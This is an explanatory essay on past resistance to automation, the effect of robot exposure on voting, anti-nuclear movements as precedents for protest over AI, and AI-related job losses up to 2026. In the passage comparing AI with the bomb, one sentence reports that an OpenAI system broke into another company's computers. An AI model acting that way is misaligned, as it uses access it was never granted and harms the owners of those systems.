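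The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November that year. Its members were worried about digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or appearance. Studios now need an actor's consent to use one and in most cases must pay again, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024). But SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who withholds consent. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* adds that the consent rule had exceptions for most work done after filming and for training AI on actors' past performances. Both unions kept or strengthened their protections in 2026. That year, the actors got studios to agree that a wholly artificial performer must add "significant additional value" (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*).

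Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024, their first coastwide strike since 1977. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* puts the number of strikers at 20,000, while Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) puts it at 45,000. Their contract had expired, and they wanted higher pay and a ban on automated cranes, trucks and gates. Their leader, Harold Daggett, had spent more than a year building support. S&P Global (2023) describes a speech in which he showed members a video of driverless vehicles at a Los Angeles terminal, with a claim that automation there and at nearby terminals had eliminated about 600 jobs.

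The dockworkers went back to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, and the two sides settled the automation question in January 2025. The union credited Donald Trump, then president-elect, who had publicly supported its position. The contract published by USMX, the employers' alliance, runs until September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Employers may still introduce other technology, including partly automated cranes that stack containers, but each of these cranes must have its own operator while ships and trucks are both being served.

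The union cannot veto a new machine outright. If local talks fail after 120 days, a joint committee takes over, and if the committee can't decide, an arbitrator does. The process could take six or seven months, plus the hearing. The ban on full automation was also less of a gain from the strike than it looks, because the previous contract already had one.

### The conditions for resistance

| Case | How workers lost out | The machine | Organization | Other work |
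|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Lower wages during a slump | In local workshops and homes | Illegal trade networks | Scarce |
| Captain Swing | Lost winter work over about 20 years | On local farms | Little that was formal | Scarce, except near factory towns |
| Automation scare | Slowly nationwide, quickly in some towns | In factories and offices | Strong unions | Increasingly plentiful |
| Hollywood | Mostly expected to lose out later | Software anyone could try | Strong unions | Few similar jobs |
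| East Coast ports | Mostly expected to lose out later | Cranes and vehicles, some in other ports | Strong union | Few jobs with similar pay |

Sudden loss of work, which Sterri and Skjelbred consider essential, is less common in these cases than one might expect. The Swing rioters had been losing work for years, and the actors and dockworkers struck mainly over losses they expected. The sudden event was usually something else, such as a broken wage agreement, a bad harvest or an expiring contract. An expiring contract is a little like Yudkowsky's fire alarm because it gives every union member the same date to act.

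Whether workers are organized seems to affect how they resist more than whether they resist. Unions with legal rights could strike and sign contracts. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had no such option, so they turned to machine breaking and arson. Organization could also prevent conflict, as it did for a decade on the West Coast docks, when the union accepted money in exchange for letting machines in.

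Scarcity of other jobs is the better-supported explanation for resistance, because Caprettini and Voth could compare parishes within the same revolt. Evidence from the 1960s also supports it. A visible machine gives people something to attack or film, but its importance is hard to judge because historians have paid less attention to cases where workers lost their jobs and didn't resist. Caprettini and Voth mention telephone operators and secretaries, whose work disappeared gradually, and observe that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare.

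### Whether protest stops a technology

None of these groups stopped the machines they opposed. The Luddites gained almost nothing, the West Coast dockworkers got money, and the writers and actors won rules about credit, consent and pay. This supports Cappelen and colleagues' view that labour unrest usually only delays automation.

However, the working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, found that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas with Swing riots. The slowdown in patenting is the more interesting result for AI because it suggests that resistance to using machines can also discourage people from inventing them. But the finding is about particular areas of England, and inventors elsewhere could keep working.

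The port contract comes closest to a prohibition, but it covers only one industry on two coasts until 2030. Fully autonomous cranes are already in use on the West Coast, where a different union negotiates. All of these groups wanted to control how their own employers used machines, and none tried to stop companies from developing more powerful ones.

### How AI differs

AI makes some of the old tactics harder to use. A knitter could walk to the workshop that held the frame and break it, and a dockworker can stop a ship from unloading. An AI model runs on computers that may be in another state or country, and a company can keep using it while its staff are on strike. If the model can do most of their work, a strike may encourage the company to rely on it more. Labor Notes reports that port employers want automation partly to make strikes less effective.

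This gives workers another reason to act before automation reaches them, as Sterri and Skjelbred suggest they might. Studios still needed writers and actors in 2023, which is one reason the unions could win concessions. But workers who act on a forecast need an organization that can persuade them to give up wages now to prevent a later loss, and few American office workers have one.

AI may also reduce employment mainly through jobs that companies never offer, as older agreements did. The 1960 dock deal protected the men already on the register and let their jobs disappear as they retired, so the loss fell on people who might have been hired later. Those people took no part in the negotiations, and most of them probably never knew they had lost anything. A graduate whom nobody hires because of AI is in a similar position today. She can still vote, but she can't strike because she has no employer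 or colleagues.

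## What automation did to voting

Economists have found that the places most exposed to industrial robots moved to the right, towards politicians who talked about trade and immigration and said very little about technology. These results give little reason to expect that job losses will turn voters against machines.

### Robots and the 2016 presidential election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump become president. They didn't know which voters had lost work to a robot, so they estimated how exposed each part of the country was to robots. For each of 19 industries, they calculated how much the number of robots per thousand workers had risen nationally between 2011 and 2015. Then, for each of 722 local labour markets, they weighted these increases by the share of workers in each industry. An area with many car workers would score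 higher than one where most people worked in hospitals and offices.

Across 3,108 counties, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose more between 2012 and 2016 where exposure to automation had risen more. The share rose about 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. But exposed counties were also more rural and less educated. After Frey and colleagues adjusted for such differences and for Chinese imports, and compared only counties in the same state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points.

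The main threat to the causal claim is that something else may have happened in the same places at the same time. Frey and colleagues therefore used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil, because recent local troubles can't have changed what an area made in 1980. This raised the gap to about 0.9 points. The instrument does not fully solve the problem, because a county full of factories in 1980 may have been losing people and businesses for decades, which could have made its voters receptive to Trump with or without robots. A second instrument, based on robot use in Europe, was too weak to help once all the adjustments were included.

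Frey and colleagues then estimated the result if robot exposure had risen less before the election. The margins below are in percentage points.

| | Actual result | Rise 10% smaller | Rise 75% smaller | Rise 95% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Trump by 0.22 | Clinton by 0.20 | Clinton by 2.92 | Clinton by 3.75 |
| Wisconsin | Trump by 0.76 | Trump by 0.66 | Clinton by 0.05 | Clinton by 0.26 |
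| Pennsylvania | Trump by 0.72 | Trump by 0.64 | Trump by 0.15 | Clinton by 0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

A candidate needs 270 electoral votes, so Hillary Clinton wins only in the last column, and only because she takes Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. The table uses the larger estimate, from the 1980 instrument. With the smaller one, even a 95 percent cut would have changed the result only in Michigan. The exercise assumes that an economy with almost no new robots would otherwise have been the same. In an election this close, anything that moved the vote by a point in the right states could have decided the result, so the study is better evidence that exposed areas leaned towards Trump than that robots decided the election.

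### Robots and the radical right in Europe

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It first examined district results from 83 elections, using a regional measure of exposure like the American one. Districts in more exposed regions shifted towards nationalist and radical-right parties.

They also estimated the exposure to automation of about 100,000 individual voters who had answered the European Social Survey. They used labour market data from the early 1990s to predict what work a person of each voter's age, sex, education and region would have done before robots spread. The voter's current job would have been misleading, because someone who lost a good factory job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant has an occupation that robots barely threaten. They then combined the prediction with how easily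 machines could do each occupation's work and how fast the voter's country was adding robots. The resulting score picks up people like the cleaner, as well as those who never got the factory job in the first place.

Radical-right voting differed by 3.5 percentage points between people a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking of exposure to automation, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. That gap is large, because average support for these parties in the sample was only around 5 percent.

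The score's ingredients are a weakness because men with little education might vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and the 2019 analysis did not control separately for age, sex and education. But the score also depends on the pace of robot adoption, so some of the evidence comes from whether similar people moved further right when robots were spreading faster. In the published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), the result also held after controlling for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, globalization and worries about status. That is reassuring, particularly as automation may cause some of those worries. Stanig told PsyPost in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that automation was one of many causes.

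It is less obvious why these voters didn't turn left, since workers at risk from automation tend to want the government to do more about inequality, which left-wing parties usually promise. Anelli and colleagues found no gain for the left, and some sign of losses for its mainstream parties. They suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of redistribution, partly because governments were short of money and the main parties had come to offer similar welfare policies. The decline of unions may also have cut a link between factory workers and the left. Later research by Anelli and others, covering 15 countries, found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved to industries where unions were already weak. Automation may therefore weaken the organizations that could have directed workers' anger at it.

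### The comparison with Chinese imports

Chinese imports are the best-studied comparison to automation. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured how exposed different parts of the United States were to these imports, and Autor and other economists later linked that exposure to political polarization and to the 2016 election. Studies in several countries have found that import competition pushed voters towards the radical right, as exposure to robots did.

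The estimated effect of robots on American voting hardly changed when Frey and colleagues also adjusted for Chinese imports and the share of jobs that companies could move abroad, so it was not simply the effect of imports. The economic effects differed too. Colantone points out in the Bocconi University article that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, while the firms that bought robots were usually successful. Job losses from robots may therefore be harder to notice than a factory closure, because the factory can stay busy while employing fewer people.

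*Anti-Globalization Sentiment* (Bisbee and Rosendorff 2021) argues that people become hostile to outsiders when imports hit their industry and they already feel insecure because few nearby jobs resemble their own. Robots could plausibly create that insecurity by reducing the number of similar jobs, and an import shock would then direct it at foreigners. Bisbee and Rosendorff did not set out to test this combination, though.

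### Why voters seldom blamed machines

In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, workers in jobs more likely to be automated were also more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This remained true after adjustments for party, education and exposure to imports. One interpretation is that they blamed foreigners for the effects of automation.

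In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, the political scientist Nicole Wu (2023) draws on a survey experiment to offer a slightly different explanation. For a decade, national surveys showed that Americans viewed technology favourably even though they worried about losing jobs to it. Wu argues that when people feel threatened by something they like, they try to protect domestic workers by restricting outsiders instead. A machinist may know that a robot replaced half of his colleagues and still want a tariff, because it might save the other half's jobs. That would help explain why people in Zhang's experiments, which Axios reported on, still opposed trade and immigration after learning that automation was the bigger threat.

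Prejudice probably plays a part too. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to propose layoffs chose more immigrants when the reason was new machinery than when it was a general restructuring. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue that moving work abroad angers people because an identifiable group of outsiders gains from it. The beneficiaries of automation are less obvious.

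But some people did blame machines. In a 2014 poll of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 that Frey and colleagues cite, 35 percent said technology was one reason they were out of work, slightly more than the 32 percent who said jobs had gone overseas. In a 2017 poll, 58 percent of adults wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people. No candidate represented that view in 2016. Trump promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which had been lost to automation, but he barely mentioned technology.

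A vote for a politician who opposes immigration doesn't prove that the voter blames immigrants for losing his job, since he can only choose among the candidates on the ballot. Misdirected blame partly explains these votes, but so does the lack of any serious candidate who wanted to restrict automation. If the lack of candidates mattered more, voting could change quickly once politicians began to campaign against AI.

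### Voters who still had jobs

Robots replaced too few people for those people alone to explain the effect of robots on the vote. The United States had about 1.7 industrial robots for every thousand workers in 2015, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that adding one robot to an area eliminates about six jobs. If every robot had eliminated six jobs, the total would have been about ten jobs per thousand workers, or 1 percent, and some of the people who lost them would not have voted.

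The rest of the effect has to come from people who kept their jobs or were never hired. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg found that people judge the economy partly by how others like them are doing. This is also why Hall expects rising unemployment to sway voters who still have jobs.

Automation may also affect voting through loss of status. Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) attributes support for right-wing populists to a feeling of relative decline, not to poverty. On this view, a bookkeeper who keeps her job while her occupation shrinks may be more drawn to such parties than a colleague who has lost his, because she still has a position to defend, while he may have given up on politics, as many of the unemployed in Marienthal did. Loss of status would also help explain why welfare payments, which replace income but not status, don't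 seem to have prevented the shift to populism.

For *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. He asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. A fifth refused even 120 percent of their salary. Those who valued their job mainly for its status were the easiest to persuade. Half of them would have left for 70 percent of their pay, while the people who found the work itself meaningful wanted 90 percent. This doesn't fit well with the idea that threatened status drives the backlash. Jacobs's explanation is that status-seekers would use the money to look for a more prestigious job. He may be right, but a worker who loses her job to AI will probably not have a guaranteed income while she looks.

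### Whether AI will be different

Robots mainly threatened factory workers, but AI seems to worry white-collar workers more. In Jacobs's survey from June and July 2026, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. In older European figures, less educated people were more worried about jobs in general. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* reports that 87.5 percent of people with little education feared that robots and AI would take people's jobs, more than 20 points above the figure for graduates. But the two groups were only three points apart on whether a robot could do their own job.

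The Indian part of Jacobs's sample exaggerates the difference between the two groups. He reached Indians online, so 84 percent of the workers among them were white-collar, and they were more worried than people elsewhere. The Indian sample probably can't account for the whole gap. To do so, by a rough calculation, about nine in ten Indian workers would have had to expect replacement, compared with fewer than one in five workers in the other countries.

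A more serious problem is that workers who expect to be replaced may not resent it. Among workers who expected AI to take their job, about half of those who valued work for its meaning, companionship or status thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with only 23 percent of those who worked mainly for the pay. Many of the 40 percent may expect to move to a better job, which would give them little reason to protest.

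People who expect to lose their jobs to AI also differ politically from the voters in the robot studies. Expecting to lose one's own job to AI had no clear link with supporting a right-wing or populist party. In Britain, where Jacobs asked more questions, white-collar workers who felt threatened leaned further left on economic policy than other white-collar workers. British workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were also more likely to call the political and economic system rigged. These are correlations from a single survey, and left-wing people may be more inclined to believe that AI will take their jobs. Still, the results suggest that workers hurt by AI won't necessarily move to the right, as those hurt by robots did.

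There are better reasons than occupation to expect voters to blame AI openly. Wu's explanation depends on Americans liking the technology that threatens them, but in all five surveys that Roser compared in 2026, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Baccini and colleagues' explanation depends on automation having no obvious winners, but AI has obvious winners in a handful of famous companies and their very rich founders. Many young Americans already say that AI has taken a job from them or from someone they know.

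Borwein and colleagues found in their survey that seeing AI as a threat to jobs does not stop people from also wanting less immigration. Office work can also move abroad, so a programmer who loses her job may not know whether it went to a machine or to a cheaper programmer in another country, and her employer may have used both. Past experience with robots suggests that politicians will have a lot of influence over whether she votes against AI or offshoring. With the economy still the top issue in the 2026 midterms, a candidate could win her vote by promising to bring jobs home, without mentioning AI.

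## Past mass movements against a technological catastrophe

The workers who fought machines were defending their wages and jobs. For loss of control, the closest precedents are the movements against nuclear tests, reactors and weapons. Although warnings of extinction came last in the ranking test, people do sometimes act on a danger that large and remote. The biggest political demonstration in American history up to 1982 was about the threat of nuclear war.

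### Strontium in the milk

In the 1950s the United States tested nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, explains how the fallout reached children in St. Louis. The wind blew it east, rain brought it down on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The milk contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth as if it were calcium.

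A group of local scientists, physicians, dentists and other residents set out to measure it, according to St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008). They asked parents to donate their children's baby teeth and collected more than 300,000. WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey* dates the project from December 1958 to 1970. Donating a tooth was hardly a protest, but it put families who might never have joined a peace march in touch with the campaign. The scientists took more of a risk. Those who questioned the tests could be disgraced as Communist sympathizers, as J. Robert Oppenheimer was, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014).

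The survey team's first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed a steady rise in strontium-90 in the baby teeth of children born in the 1950s, and Missouri Encyclopedia mentions a 1963 announcement of a thirty-fold increase since 1951. Accounts of the survey often cite a more dramatic finding, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and say it helped persuade President Kennedy to sign the test ban treaty of 1963. That finding can't have helped persuade him, because children start losing their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected many teeth from the 1963 babies until the end of the decade.

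PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* acknowledges that Kennedy already wanted a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both sides another reason to negotiate. The campaign probably did more to help Kennedy win support for the treaty than to persuade him to seek one. Eric Reiss, a physician, presented the tooth results to the Senate when he testified for the treaty, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. When Kennedy announced the agreement in July 1963, he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood".

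The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in about four years. But countries could still test underground if the fallout stayed within their borders. The Vintage News (2022) notes that governments didn't sign a ban on all tests for about another 33 years. The treaty dealt with the harm that had alarmed parents, but the arms race continued. Strontium-90 had made people act on nuclear weapons by giving them a smaller, more immediate danger to fear, and governments could remove that danger without giving up the weapons.

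### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Twelve days earlier *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-accident at a nuclear plant, had opened in more than 600 American cinemas. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could leave an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable (Walker, *Three Mile Island*, 2004). The real accident did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten the health of people living nearby, but they had no way of knowing that.

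*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from a Stanford fellowship programme, describes how the plant operator's spokesman ruled out a meltdown and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) soon afterwards said that one was possible. Many people who fled said they left because of the conflicting statements. In a New York Times poll, 36 percent of respondents believed the accident would produce a mushroom cloud, which a reactor cannot do. Some earlier American nuclear accidents had killed people and attracted much less attention. Yudkowsky remarked in passing that a panic about AI would come by coincidence, perhaps after a film, and Three Mile Island fits that description fairly well.

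On 8 April about 1,000 people rallied at the state capitol in Harrisburg. *The rally* (O'Brien, 1979), a report for the local newspaper *The Sentinel*, described most of them as central Pennsylvania's middle class, including factory workers, mothers with prams and old men. Ken Cassidy, a factory worker with a pregnant wife and a baby, said he didn't know whom to believe. The organizers, Three Mile Island Alert, had opposed the plant for several years but had little experience of large events, and the loudspeakers kept failing. In Granovetter's terms, the organizers were a few people with very low thresholds, and the accident brought them a crowd of newcomers.

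Edward Walsh, whose idea of suddenly imposed grievances came from this accident, studied who those newcomers were. Walsh and Warland (1983), in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, found that only 5 percent of residents had no opinion on whether the plant should reopen. Among supporters of reopening, 2 percent joined an organization, compared with 13 percent of opponents. Thirteen percent is high for most causes, but low for people who had recently had to consider fleeing their homes.

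The activists were more liberal than the opponents who did nothing, more involved in politics before the accident, and more likely to have disliked nuclear power already. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, compared four protest groups that formed after the accident and found that the way people became activists varied by community. In the two larger communities, many activists had protested before and recruited through friends. In the other two, people without such ties came together because they shared a grievance. So an accident can create activists where there were few before, but in two of these four groups it mainly mobilized people who were already experienced.

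In *Catastrophe and Control*, Roush (1994) studied five disasters, including two New York blackouts, and argued that each revealed how a large system worked and who controlled it. Citizens then used this knowledge to challenge the experts. Walsh spent six years of fieldwork following the campaign around Three Mile Island against restarting the undamaged reactor. Citizens fought the restart as far as the final court appeals but lost, and the reactor restarted in 1985.

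Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, the two sides were level at about 45 percent. Support recovered within months, then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage. In Austin, Texas, a February poll had found nearly 60 percent in favour of the city's share in a nuclear project. When the city voted on 6 April, nine days after the accident began, opponents lost with 49 percent of the vote, according to The Dickinsonian.

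President Carter appointed a commission, and its report led to a reorganization of the NRC. According to the Stanford essay, the reforms were largely ineffective because the agency often failed to inspect plants and its staff sometimes lacked the knowledge to see what needed changing. The industry's self-regulation apparently worked better. From 1976 to 1990, companies cancelled or abandoned nearly half of their announced reactor projects, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). But costs and older regulations explain much of that, and the cancellations began before the accident. Protests against the industry declined as it shrank.

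### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups were asking their government to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. In a speech that December, Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. Wittner traces the movement to that speech in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her proposal of April 1980 called for a "mutual freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". People could understand it without knowing anything about missiles. Cortright (2024) points out in *Peace Movements and Policy* that the proposal was also harder to dismiss as anti-American because it applied to both sides.

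Activists for a nuclear freeze began with small towns. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it. Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up, won the presidency on the same day, and 30 of the 33 communities he carried in the area also backed the freeze, Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The campaign turned down offers to base itself on the East Coast and put its headquarters in St. Louis. By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had voted in favour. If Kuran is right about hidden opinions, a town meeting is a good place to spread a movement because people can see that their neighbours agree with them.

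The churches mattered at least as much. Unlike a new protest group, a church already has members who meet every week. Every major American religious body except the fundamentalist denominations endorsed the freeze. The Catholic bishops drafted a letter condemning the arms race and the idea of a winnable nuclear war, and the evangelist Billy Graham, a friend of Reagan's, spoke for the campaign. The White House worried about losing Catholic votes and did not dare to attack the bishops directly.

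On 12 June 1982 a crowd marched to New York's Central Park. Wittner puts it at nearly a million, while Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* says about three-quarters of a million. That autumn ten states, with about a third of the country's electorate, voted on a nuclear freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. In California, Reagan's home state, it won by 52 percent to 48 after he campaigned against it. More than 11 million people voted for it across the country.

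Officials, rather than an accident, helped the organizers by making an old danger look like a current decision. Détente, the thaw in relations with the Soviet Union during the 1970s, had collapsed, and members of the new Reagan administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, a third of respondents thought Reagan's policies were making such a war more likely. Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* described what a nuclear war would do, and in April people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils during a week of events about nuclear war.

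The Nation's *Remembering June 12* traces the movement back to the 1970s protests against nuclear power, and Maar thinks the accident at the Three Mile Island power station was still on people's minds. The accident may have helped the movement by leaving behind activists and a general unease about anything nuclear.

Economic worries were also part of the freeze movement. The theme of the New York rally was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", which offered something to people who cared more about social spending than missiles. In April 1982, during a deep recession, White House aide Red Cavaney urged colleagues to take the movement seriously, but even he assumed that jobs would come first. He warned that the freeze could dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs".

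### Why the freeze faded

The campaign originally planned to build local support for several years before entering national politics. Members of Congress took up the freeze sooner, and the activists could hardly refuse. As the resolution went through the House of Representatives, amendments lengthened it from 16 lines to 152. It passed in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but it let the two governments decide "when and how" to freeze instead of calling for an immediate halt. Leon Panetta, a Democrat, told his colleagues that hawks and doves could both read whatever they liked into it. A week later Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that November.

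The White House had meanwhile begun to adopt the language of the freeze movement. One official argued in an internal memo that the administration could not win over the movement's supporters otherwise. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield, which let him promise safety from nuclear war without stopping the build-up. That September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow.

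In November 1983 nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. White House staff prepared 26 possible responses, and the secretary of state appeared on air afterwards to argue that the film showed why Reagan's policies were right. Fear alone did not revive the nuclear freeze movement, and news coverage of the freeze fell away after 1983. No real accident reinforced the film's warning, as Three Mile Island had done for *The China Syndrome*.

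Polls in 1983 found average support for the nuclear freeze of 72 percent. The next year Reagan won re-election in a landslide over Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. Voters evidently supported the freeze but didn't base their vote on it, and *The Argument*'s poll found the same gap on AI. Maar also blames Mondale for not making arms control central to his campaign.

### What historians credit it with

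Wittner and Cortright both give the freeze considerable credit for the arms treaties that followed. Wittner argues that Reagan changed his language under political pressure, and quotes him telling his secretary of state in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements. Cortright adds that years of lobbying helped cut the MX programme from 200 missiles to 50. The original plan to base the missiles across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada was defeated earlier and more easily because ranchers, Native American communities and the Mormon Church opposed it.

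Other historians disagree. Maar names J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among those who doubt that the movement had much influence, and Paul Lettow among those who emphasize Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Cortright is not a neutral witness, since he took part in these campaigns and was one of more than 13,000 people arrested at the Nevada test site.

White House memos show that officials feared the freeze movement and changed their public language partly in response. Its effect on the treaties is harder to establish, because negotiations stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power, and he might have found Reagan willing to make a deal even without the movement. The freeze itself, the movement's one demand, never became American policy.

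### Climate change

Climate change is a useful contrast because it has no single decision or date to organize around. For many years, most Americans have told pollsters that they worry about it but rank it well below the economy. Protest has come in surges. Greta Thunberg began protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, which makes her close to a real-life example of Granovetter's person with a threshold of zero, who acts even if no one else does. Student strikes spread around the world within a year or so. In 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of central London, and NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) credits the group with getting Parliament to adopt the phrase "climate emergency".

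Those surges came without much change in what scientists were saying, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to mobilize people over a slow danger. But they didn't keep climate change at the top of voters' concerns. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* attributes the climate movement's success partly to linking the long-term danger to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The strontium campaign had done the same with contaminated milk.

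### What AI has in common with the bomb

The nuclear movements had several advantages, though not all of them had every one.

| | Simple demand | Local or bodily harm | Respected voices | Who seemed reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Stop testing in the open air | Strontium-90 in children | Scientists, doctors, dentists | Governments that kept testing |
| Three Mile Island | Keep the plant shut | Feared radiation near home | Local parents, some doctors | A company that gave false assurances |
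| Freeze | Both sides stop building | Little, except near planned missile sites | Churches, doctors, former officials | Officials who talked of winning a nuclear war |

The freeze was the largest of these movements and followed the least physical harm, so people can be moved to march without having been hurt or believing they have been. A demand that was easy to repeat, a government that seemed careless and help from the churches were apparently enough. But these are all cases where a movement formed. The comparison should also include the earlier reactor accidents that hardly anyone noticed, some of which did more physical harm than Three Mile Island.

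AI protesters have the beginnings of a simple demand. At a London march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, a speaker said that people worried about safety, labour, democracy and art had reached the same conclusion, "slow down" (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). That demand is shorter than the freeze but vaguer. Forsberg listed the activities that had to stop, and a government could tell whether a bomb had gone off, but "slow down" could mean many things. If Congress could turn 16 clear lines into 152 muddled ones, a vague slogan would probably fare worse.

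Scientists and even the heads of AI companies have warned about AI, but Engagious found that the executives' warnings did little to move conservatives. The nuclear freeze campaign had the support of bishops, whom conservatives found harder to ignore. Loss of control also lacks the kind of physical evidence that alarmed parents about nuclear tests, when strontium-90 from fallout was found in children's teeth. An OpenAI system broke into another company's computers, but an incident like that leaves no trace in a child's body.

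AI executives who warn of catastrophe but keep building AI may look as reckless as Reagan's officials did. That could anger people, many of whom already distrust large technology companies. But the public can't vote executives out. Reagan had to adopt his opponents' language, but many AI companies already talk about safety, so a movement may find it harder to show how its demands differ from what the companies say they are doing.

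The bomb was also less abstract than this comparison suggests, because by 1982 people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They had to imagine a larger war, but not a new kind of weapon, and nobody could call the bomb science fiction. No AI system has escaped human control and killed a city's population. The freeze is good evidence that people will act to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened yet, but much weaker evidence that they will do so when the catastrophe is unlike anything they have seen.

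Governments also owned the weapons, so two leaders could agree to a freeze without taking away anything most of their citizens used. Private companies own the most powerful AI systems, so a president who wanted to freeze AI would need legal power over those companies as well as an agreement with other countries. Many of the people whose support the president needed would be using the companies' products at work.

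## Job losses and the revolt against data centres in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, AI had probably caused many Americans to lose or miss out on a job, but most had no way of knowing it because employers were mainly hiring fewer people. Only a few groups of workers went on strike over AI. Far more people took action against data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI systems.

### Jobs that nobody offered

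In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. The actual number was about 32 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers found the gap came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

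White-collar employment might have departed from that line even without AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. But the number of white-collar jobs also actually fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has a lower estimate of AI's share. In June it put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If AI had eliminated that many net jobs every month since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the total after four years would be about 530,000, or roughly a third of the shortfall.

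The most detailed evidence concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed groups 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

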